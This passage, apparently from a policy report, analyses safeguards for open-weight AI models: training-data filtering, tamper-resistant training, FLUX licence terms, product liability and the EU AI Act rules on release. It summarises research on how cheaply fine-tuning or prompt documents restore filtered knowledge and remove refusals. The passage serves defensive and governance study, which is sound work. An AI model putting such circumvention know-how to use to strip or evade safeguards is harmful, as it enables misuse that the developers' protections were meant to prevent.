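Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is only a small obstacle to someone who retrains the model deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price of one such fine-tuning run at about $50. They assume this would recover everything the filter removed, which EleutherAI's account doesn't support. But even if full recovery took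 ten times as long, it would cost only about $500.

The case for filtering therefore depends more on the attacker's data than on his computing budget. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect good material. Dangerous material may be harder to find than the harmless substitute they used, though they say nobody understands well how the effort of collecting it relates to the results. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who lack such data.

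That hope seems reasonable for a novice working alone. It is weaker once somebody shares a retrained copy, as the biology start-up in METR's example might, because everybody would then have access to much of the missing knowledge.

### Trials in 2026

Researchers later tried to make missing knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

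Their largest word-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about a thirtieth. The word-filtered model could still write sentences about medicine, but they were mostly nonsense, such as an answer that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

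Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning, a defence that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. With document filtering, the method closest to the one in *Deep Ignorance*, it took only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and rival defences, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. Medicine is a broad subject, and a model may learn more of it from whatever the filter misses.

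Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at the removed subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. The table shows the results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion weights.

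| Method | Fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and training against the subject | 2.09 million tokens |

Training against the subject made recovery 20 times harder than removing documents alone did. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text the model had originally learned from, which would hardly deter anyone who had the data.

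Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation, and developers usually publish their weights. Leaving all viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses but had little effect on predictions about other proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, lost the most, but fine-tuning it on the removed proteins restored its performance for $47 to $79.

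Filtering had a larger effect in larger models in the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, which is encouraging for developers of very large models. But even the models in *Deep Ignorance* had only 6.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. The main evidence from a leading developer is less encouraging, since gpt-oss, whose training data was filtered, still matched o4-mini in biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

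That result contradicts O'Brien and colleagues less than it seems to. A large model can learn a great deal from the biology data that OpenAI kept, whereas the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything on its subject. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Still, the result suggests that a developer who reports filtering the training data should also report how much knowledge of the filtered subject the model retains.

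### Documents, habits and hacking

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. A model connected to a search engine could therefore find much of what its developer left out.

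O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for such documents can also read them, so the model adds little. This is true of a simple fact, but less true of a difficult paper that a novice wouldn't understand without the model's help. The same weakness helps honest specialists, such as a vaccine laboratory that could give its own papers to a filtered model and get good answers about them without retraining it.

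Filtering also does little about harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as encouraging a teenager to harm herself. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic text removed. These models resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones, and were more easily led to give harmful answers when the prompt included examples of such answers. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but fails for general habits such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

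Sometimes the dangerous knowledge is also what makes the model useful. The clinic's chatbot needs information about which doses of a medicine are safe, and that information often reveals which doses are unsafe. The clinic could hardly use the models that Rathi and Radford trained, and is better off with a model that contains this knowledge and an output filter to screen its answers.

Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. A developer could remove guides to breaking into networks, but a model that understands software well might still work out an attack. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which tests a related method, reports that harmless and hazardous knowledge are closer together in security than in biology. The researchers had to add thousands of security documents to the training data to stop the model from refusing harmless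 questions. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking for reasons such as managing its time badly. If a lack of general skills is what limits a model, removing documents about hacking won't stop later models from improving.

There is some contrary evidence. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that store sensitive knowledge in separate modules, which the developer can switch off or delete. In models with up to 5 billion weights, this worked about as well as filtering, and it worked for both cybersecurity and virology. Results from such small models can't show whether a much stronger one could reinvent attacks it never read about.

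The modules would also spare developers from training separate models. Anthropic, which collaborated on that research, calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because a developer who wants one version with advanced virology and another without it has to train two models. With modules, Z.ai could have published GLM-5.3 without the hacking one and given the full version to vetted defenders. But a company in the middle of a break-in, as Hugging Face was in July 2026, would have had to apply for the module first.

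### Safeguards that try to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training instead leaves most of the training data alone and tries to make a safeguard hard to remove afterwards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that imitates an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's training and adjusts the weights so that such attacks achieve less. They tried it on both weapons knowledge and refusals, and described it as the first method to survive the attacks they tested.

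The claim did not hold up for long. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, found that evaluations could easily make such safeguards look more durable than they were. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that study and another found that the 2024 method resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their experiments for these reasons and because it takes a lot of computing power. Their experiments showed that filtering outlasts circuit breaking, but did not compare filtering directly with tamper-resistant training.

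A defence that survives the attacks its inventors thought of may still fail against a slightly different one, and this was still a problem in 2026. Each team chooses its own attacks and measures, and *TamperBench* (2026) describes a resulting crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation. It offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that safeguards which leave harmful knowledge in the model remain vulnerable to attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The title of *A Few Steps Further* (2026) refers to defences that erode under continued training.

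Tamper-resistant training may still be worth using if it slows the removal of guardrails and doesn't harm the model. But a developer shouldn't treat passing a tamper-resistance test as enough reason to publish a dangerous model, since attackers can keep trying new methods for as long as the weights are available.

Another idea is to encrypt the weights. This protects the file during storage and transfer, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run them, and its owner can then copy them. A hardware lock is meant to prevent this by keeping the key inside a secure processor that runs only approved software. Some data-centre processors offer this protection, but few people have one at home. Computers can also run a model without decrypting its weights, but the methods are so slow that researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small models.

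None of the open-weight models in the earlier cases had such a lock. Locking a model would also defeat much of the purpose of open weights, because outsiders couldn't inspect or adapt it.

### What a removable filter can add

O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one layer among several because different defences fail in different ways. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it better at resisting prompts that contained examples of the answers an attacker wanted. Circuit breaking also kept models from using the biology summaries in a prompt. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

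A wrapper guardrail could cover the same gap for a deployer. Suppose a university runs a filtered model with a search tool for its biology students. A guard model could read each search result and block any with dangerous details before they reach the main model. Students couldn't switch the guard off because the university controls the software. If the guard missed a dangerous question, the filtered weights would still offer some protection, because the model couldn't answer it from memory.

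| Who wants the dangerous answer | Effect of the missing knowledge | What the removable filter adds |
|---|---|---|
| A student using the university's chatbot | The model can't answer from memory | It can block documents that contain the answer |
| A novice with his own copy | The model can't answer unless he finds the right documents | Nothing, because he can leave it out |
| A team with good data and some computing power | The team has to retrain the model first | Nothing, because the team can leave it out |

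Filtering the training data is useful in the novice's case because nobody can impose a wrapper on a model he runs locally. He may still find a copy retrained on the missing material, as he can now find models without refusals, but someone has to make that copy first, which takes data as well as skill.

Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical words filtered out learned this better than an unfiltered one. The model trained with whole medical documents filtered out learned it badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A homework helper built on that model might refuse to explain fractions, and its developer would be tempted to remove the refusals. Developers who combine filtering with refusals therefore need to test them together, on ordinary questions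 as well as dangerous ones.

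## FLUX licences and liability when a guard is removed

A developer can forbid people to remove a safeguard even if it can't stop them. Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founders helped create Stable Diffusion, does this for several of its FLUX image models. Their licences require users to filter or check the pictures they generate. Deleting the filter is as easy as it was in 2022, but doing so may now break a contract and affect who has to pay if someone is harmed.

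### What the FLUX licences require

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* covers free use of several downloadable models, including one with 9 billion weights called FLUX.2 klein 9B. Users have two options:

- They can run a filter that prevents unlawful or infringing content, either the one Black Forest Labs supplies or another.
- They can review the pictures for such content before showing or sending them to anyone, even privately.

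The duty applies to both hobbyists and research laboratories. But a hobbyist who looks at each picture before sharing it seems to meet the second option, so switching off the filter doesn't automatically put her in breach.

Another clause bans removing "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model, or enabling functions the company has disabled. It is unclear whether the supplied filter counts as a protection, but it probably doesn't, since the licence lets users choose a different filter or none. Fine-tuning the model to produce fake nudes that the company trained it not to produce looks like a much clearer breach.

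The required filter only has to catch unlawful or infringing pictures, so it could let through legal gore. The children's drawing app couldn't rely on this licence anyway, because the licence excludes any use that directly involves or affects end users, so its maker would need a paid one. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, revised in August 2026, offer the same choice between filtering and review. They also let Black Forest Labs insist on reasonable filters that it supplies or endorses, and require customers to report data such as how many images they generate.

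A smaller FLUX.2 model, with 4 billion weights, comes with no such duty. Its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, only encourages deployers to use filters. The card lists fake intimate images and harassment among the uses it rules out, but adds that nothing in it changes the model's licence. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. The drawing app could therefore run this model without a filter and without breaking the licence.

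A deployer may still get a filter even when it has no duty to have one. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* describes a trial service for a 4-billion-parameter model and lists terms for NVIDIA's own guardrail alongside the model's terms.

Meta's Llama 4 licence falls between these two. Its use policy prohibits a long list of harmful uses and bans the intentional removal of safety measures, but it doesn't require a filter.

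| Licence | Must users filter or review output? | Does it ban removing safeguards? | Must users cover claims against the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Non-Commercial v2.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 | No | No | No |

Sharing a copy of Llama 4 with its guardrails removed therefore probably breaks its licence, but removing the guardrails from gpt-oss does not, because OpenAI released that model under Apache 2.0.

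Users also have to check which licence came with their copy. Black Forest Labs' website lists version 2.0 of the non-commercial licence, from November 2025, but a copy of the 9-billion-weight model on Hugging Face comes with version 2.1. The company's newest downloadable image model has a different licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

### What follows a breach

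A breach ends the non-commercial licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the model. The user must also indemnify Black Forest Labs, which means covering its losses if someone makes a claim against it. The indemnity specifically covers losses that arise because the user failed to run a required filter.

An indemnity is worth only what whoever gives it can pay. A hobbyist could hardly cover a large damages award, though a business might. Companies between the licensor and the users can pass the obligation on to those users. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* required users of Invoke's image service to indemnify both Invoke and Black Forest Labs for claims over the users' prompts and pictures.

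None of this gives rights to the people in the pictures. The licence says it benefits no third parties, so a woman whose neighbour makes a fake nude of her can't sue him for breaking the filter clause. She would have to rely on other law, such as the British offence of creating intimate images without consent.

### Little sign of enforcement

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) calls the company's licences "enforceable" and says that the company sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. The paper doesn't say how many requests the company has sent, to whom, or whether any concerned a missing filter, and it doesn't mention a lawsuit.

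The company also reserves the right to check at random whether known deployers have a filter or a review process, according to its model card for the larger FLUX.2 dev, which Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* reproduces. On the official download page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, people must share their contact details and agree to the licence before they get the weights. Unsloth, which publishes modified and repackaged models, offers the same weights without that step. Unsloth may be doing nothing wrong, since it keeps the licence terms and the licence allows people to pass on copies. But Black Forest Labs gets no list of the people who download from Unsloth, so it may not know which deployers to check.

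Those people could also argue that they never agreed to the licence. It treats downloading as agreement, but a court might want proof that they saw the terms. A copyright claim would avoid this problem, because copyright binds people who never agreed to a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of a free software licence can infringe copyright as well as break a contract.

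Enforcing the licence through copyright works only if copyright protects the model's weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it mostly doesn't, because a training process produces the weights rather than a human author. They also found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaching their terms, but that none had sued for damages or an injunction. They would prefer legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

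Their argument is strongest for anonymous downloaders. A paying customer has signed a contract, reports its usage and has money to lose, so it has good reason to keep a filter on whatever the status of the weights. The argument hardly applies to a developer's own service. According to the model card reproduced in NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, outside developers can't adjust or remove the hosted filters for child abuse images and fake intimate images.

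### A safety gate with a hole in it

Courts dealt with removable guards long before software had them. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court considered an injury from a plastic-moulding machine. Reed-Prentice had fitted the machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands out and stopped it from running while the gate was open. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate so that it could mould beads onto a nylon cord, which was impractical with the gate intact. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old operator, put his hand through the hole, and the machine crushed it.

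A jury assigned 40% of the blame to Reed-Prentice and 60% to the factory, but the court threw out the claim against Reed-Prentice. It held that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect if someone else substantially alters a safe product after the sale and the alteration causes the injury. A manufacturer also doesn't have to design a guard that nobody can bypass. Robinson had evidence that Reed-Prentice should have foreseen the change, but the court considered that irrelevant where the factory had deliberately bypassed the safety feature.

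If a court treated an open-weight model the same way, the developer would be in Reed-Prentice's position and the person who removed the refusals would be in the factory's. The guard would then protect the developer even after someone removed it, because it would show that the model was safer when released.

Later New York cases narrowed this protection in ways that could matter for AI:

- In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift had a removable overhead guard. The court let the claim proceed because the manufacturer might have deliberately designed the forklift for use without it.
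- In *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), the owner of a digging machine had taken off a damaged plastic shield, and a girl lost her arm. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence that the shield was too flimsy for normal use.

A lawyer for someone injured with the help of a model whose refusals had been removed could use both cases, because developers publish weights partly so that people can modify them, and current refusals can be removed in minutes. The developer could answer that it invited people to change the model's style or subject knowledge, not its safety training. It could also say that Hoover's shield failed in ordinary farm work, whereas most people who remove refusals do so on purpose. That answer wouldn't help much if a company had unintentionally weakened the refusals by fine-tuning the model on school exercises.

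### The duty to warn

A manufacturer that isn't liable for a product's design may still have to warn people about its dangers. Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder at the New York grocery store where he worked. The store had removed the grinder's guard. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with the guard but no warning against using it without one. It then learned that many customers were removing the guards, and started putting warnings on its grinders in 1962.

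In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court that had decided *Robinson* held that a manufacturer may have to warn of dangers from modifications it can foresee. It reasoned mainly that nobody can design a machine that resists every future alteration, but adding a warning is cheap. The duty does not cover obvious dangers. A jury had put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the store, and a second jury found Liriano himself one-third responsible.

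The model cards for gpt-oss and Inkling already contain some warnings of this kind, but Stability AI did not warn that its 2022 filter ignored violence. A developer that follows *Liriano* should probably also warn that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, since that danger isn't obvious to most customers.

A warning does much less to protect people who aren't using the product. Robinson and Liriano were both operating the machines that injured them, and Liriano might have acted differently if he had read a warning label. A poisoner who downloads a model with its guardrails removed already knows that it will answer dangerous questions, and his victim never sees the warning on the model card.

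US courts also haven't settled whether product liability covers AI models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed after a teenager's suicide. The app ran on its developer's servers, so the court didn't have to decide who is liable when a third party changes a model's weights.

### The new EU rules

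The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on product liability counts software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, including under the EU AI Act where its safety duties apply.

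The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. An invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself. The woman in the fake nude would have a claim only if the image had made her ill, and she would still have to show that the software was defective.

#### Free software and commercial activity

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university that publishes a model at no charge would normally qualify. If a company then builds that model into a product it sells, the company, rather than the university, can be liable for the model's defects.

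The exemption probably doesn't protect the FLUX models released under the non-commercial licence. The directive describes open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, and this licence forbids commercial use. Black Forest Labs also sells licences for some of these models.

The Apache-licensed FLUX models are harder to classify as commercial or non-commercial. They are free to download, but the business that develops them may gain paying customers from the release. The directive treats supply as commercial if it is in exchange for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A download page that asks for contact details, as the one for FLUX.2 dev does, could therefore be a reason to treat a release as commercial, depending on how the developer uses those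 details.

#### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as a manufacturer, unless they prove that the defect lay in a part they didn't change. The original manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product.

Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, the directive treats a change as substantial if it meets two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

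Removing a model's refusals clearly meets the second condition. The first may not be met if the developer tested the same change before release. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals itself before releasing the model, so its risk assessment did foresee the change. On a literal reading, someone who later did the same and sold the result might not count as having substantially modified the model. Courts could avoid this by reading "foreseen" as covering only changes that the manufacturer planned for or accepted as safe. Otherwise a developer that ran a worst-case test would be in a weaker position than one that never considered the problem.

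The table applies these rules to a model that a company releases commercially. It assumes that removing the refusals is a substantial modification.

| What happens to the model | Who may be liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| A vendor builds it into a patient chatbot, and the chatbot gives a dangerous dose | The vendor, and the developer if the model itself was defective |
| The vendor removes the refusals first, which causes the dangerous answer | The vendor; the developer only if the original model was also defective |
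| A hobbyist shares a stripped copy for free, with no commercial purpose | Probably not the hobbyist |
| A student deletes the filter on her own laptop | Not the student, who has put nothing on the market |

The hobbyist and the student could still be liable under ordinary national fault rules, or be committing a crime. But the directive leaves a gap where stripped copies are most common, because many people share them for free.

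The directive is less favourable to manufacturers than *Robinson* in one respect. If a product was defective when released, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A dispute over a stripped model would therefore depend on whether the original was defective because its refusals could be removed in minutes. That seems hard to prove today, because no open-weight developer has refusals that reliably survive attempts to remove them, so people can hardly be entitled to expect them. It would become easier if tamper-resistant training started to work and some developers didn't use it.

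The directive stops manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person, so the FLUX licence term that the models come "as is" would not defeat a patient's claim. An indemnity can still determine which company bears the cost afterwards.

#### National laws

EU countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill to do so in December 2025. Countries can't make the main rules stricter or looser, but they can make some choices, such as whether to let manufacturers defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

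Models released before the deadline remain under the older rules, which date from 1985 and don't mention software. FLUX 3 Image Klein came out in October 2026, so the new rules don't seem to apply to it, although a court may have to decide whether a later version or download counts as a new release.

### Scholars disagree about open weights

Legal scholars disagree about how liable a developer should be when someone else misuses its model. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, warn that developers who neglect leading safety practices, such as thorough testing and robust safeguards against misuse, may greatly increase their exposure to liability. They also expect courts in different states to treat third-party misuse differently. On this approach, a removable guard counts in the developer's favour, but perhaps only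 slightly if the developer knew how quickly users would remove it.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for the resulting harm even if they had been careful, so including a guard would not excuse them. They would have to judge whether publishing the weights was worth the expected claims, including claims over copies that other people had altered.

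Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) object in *Considerations for governing open foundation models* that liability for downstream harm would fall especially hard on open developers, who can't monitor or control what others do with the weights. Some developers would stop publishing weights, and that would hurt the clinic, which wants a model on its own servers, as well as the people who misuse models.

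The objection is persuasive for harms like the neighbour's fake nude, where the person who made the image chose to do so, is easy to identify, and could have used many other models. It is weaker if a new model gives an anonymous attacker an ability that no earlier model had. The attacker may never pay for the damage, and only the developer could have prevented it, by withholding the weights. Courts could distinguish the two cases by assessing marginal risk, though they would need better evidence than most developers now publish.

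### Proving who changed the model

Whichever rule applies, the developer and an honest deployer need to show what they supplied. The hole in Reed-Prentice's gate was easy to see, but an altered model looks the same from outside. An expert can detect the alteration by comparing the model's weights with the original file.

The FLUX licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to say that they changed it, and Apache 2.0 requires a notice in every modified file. Someone who uploads a copy without the guard for criminals may leave the notice out, but an honest vendor that includes it can use it to show which version it received and what it did afterwards.

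Deleting a filter is harder to prove, because it doesn't change the weights. If the clinic's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, the vendor may say that it delivered the software with a working filter, and the clinic may say that there never was one. Dated copies of the software and a log of every change to the filter's settings would help settle the dispute. The clinic has as much reason as the vendor to keep these records, since it may need to prove that it left the filter on.

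## The EU Code of Practice and other rules on release

Unlike liability rules, which apply once somebody has been hurt, rules on release apply when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. They could let the developer cite a filter as a reason to publish. The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind. They recognise filters as safeguards but also require the developer to consider how easily people could remove them, so a filter that anyone can delete counts for little in the decision.

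### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market under their own name. Offering the weights for download counts as putting a model on the market. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

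A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale:

calculations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

By this rule, training each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations, less than 1/400 of the threshold. A model that used 100 billion weights for each token would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and let people use, modify and share the model without charge. A model under the non-commercial FLUX licence would not qualify because the licence restricts use.

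The exemption covers documentation duties, which publication partly replaces because anyone can inspect a published model. It doesn't extend to models with systemic risk, apparently because publication doesn't reveal whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and because it ends the provider's control over who uses the model.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The relevant part of the Code is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The experts who led the work assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few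 years.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights 23 days later. If GLM-5.3 has systemic risk, Z.ai had to meet these duties in the EU whether or not it had signed the Code.

### How the Code treats removable safeguards

The Code's examples of safeguards include input and output filters, refusal training, cleaned training data and staged release. They also include offering tools that other people can use to reduce the risk, which seems to cover guard models like Llama Guard. A developer can therefore claim some credit for publishing one.

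How much credit a safeguard gets under the Code depends on who could get round it. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against fine-tuning attacks, and developers must take their release strategy into account. A filter on a hosted service may meet this standard, but the same filter shipped with downloadable weights probably doesn't.

Several other passages make it hard to rely on a removable safeguard:

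- The developer must decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".
- Testers must be able to get as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods.
- The developer's report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.
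- In most of the Code, "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards.

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss would cover much of this. Publishing the refusal rate of the original model would not.

### A release that depends on a bundled filter

Suppose a developer has not taught its model, which is above the threshold, to refuse anything. Without safeguards, the model completes 60 of 100 tasks that a novice would need help with to make a biological weapon. The developer bundles a guard model with it that stops 95% of these successes, leaving 3. The developer has set a maximum of 10 in its safety framework.

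| | Hosted service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the guard | The developer | Anyone |
| Tasks completed with the guard on | 3 | 3 |
| Tasks completed for a determined attacker | More than 3, depending on jailbreaks | 60 |
| Within the limit of 10 | Possibly | No |

The Code requires the developer to consider the people who would misuse the model, even if most users will leave the guard on. It mentions licence terms as one way to restrict a release, but a licence that forbids removing the guard wouldn't stop these people.

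The developer would do better to keep the model on its own servers, or to train a new version without the dangerous material and test it again. It could then publish the weights if the new version stayed within the limit without the guard.

This is the most natural reading of the text, but the Code doesn't expressly rule out counting a deletable filter as a safeguard. Developers also set their own limits, though they must make them measurable and justify them to the AI Office. That is an improvement on the undisclosed biology threshold that METR asked OpenAI about. But a developer that chose a limit of 70 instead of 10 could publish the model without any guard, unless the AI Office objected.

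The Code also lets developers compare their models with existing ones, but on stricter terms than Thinking Machines used. A developer can skip some of the work the Code requires if its model is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". Another open-weight model can serve as the reference only if the developer knows enough about it and there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If that model was released after the Code, it must also have gone through the full risk assessment. These conditions should keep a careless release from automatically lowering the standard for the next one.

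The Code is less informative about the student or the clinic's patients. Every developer must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. A removable filter does little against most of these harms. Public mental health appears only among the examples of other risks to consider. The Code also covers models, not the applications companies build on them, so it doesn't require the clinic to install a filter.

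### What the developer still owes after publication

Some duties end when the weights come out. The developer no longer has to protect them from theft, since everybody can have them. Others continue:

- The developer must watch for signs of misuse, for example by following public forums, software repositories and known malware.
- If its model contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report it within five days of finding out. The limit is ten days for a death.
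- The developer must update its report to the AI Office if something undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, such as a new way to get more out of the model.

If someone breaks into the clinic's network with a stripped copy, the developer may never learn which model the attacker used, so the five days may never start. The Code also allows for withdrawing or recalling a model whose risk proves unacceptable, but once the weights are published, the developer can only take down its own download page.

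People who modify a model rarely take over these duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

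Removing refusals takes far less computation than the limit. Anthropic needed about 2,200 processor hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Even if each processor ran at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the top speed of an H100, the total would be about 8 × 10²¹ calculations, less than a four-hundredth of the limit. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training.

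The high limit exempts a company that fine-tunes a homework helper from duties meant for the largest developers. But the limit depends on how much work goes into a change rather than how dangerous the change is, so it also exempts a person who uploads a copy with its guardrails removed. The test in the EU's product liability rules is whether a change creates or increases a hazard, which suits this problem better.

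### The EU ban on sexual image generators

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the start of the ban, which EU lawmakers had added to the Act in July. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording. A provider breaks it in either of two cases:

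- The system's intended purpose is to make such images.
- Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and correct misuse.

A nudification app falls under the first case. A general image model such as Stable Diffusion could fall under the second, so its safeguards matter.

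The explanatory text in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists filters, prompt guardrails, refusal training and cleaned data as possible safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider must also account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards that need no "significant technical modification".

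Much therefore depends on whether deleting a filter is a significant modification, and it probably isn't. Removing Stable Diffusion's filter meant changing some code, with no training and no loss of quality. If a downloadable model readily makes nudes of real people once the filter is gone, the filter alone is unlikely to be an adequate safeguard. Cleaned training data is more likely to be adequate, because restoring what is missing takes further training. The small add-on files that offenders share are harder to classify, because they take some skill to make but very little to use.

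The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version could settle these questions and clarify when the ban covers a bare weights file, since the ban applies to AI "systems" and the file does nothing until someone loads it into other software.

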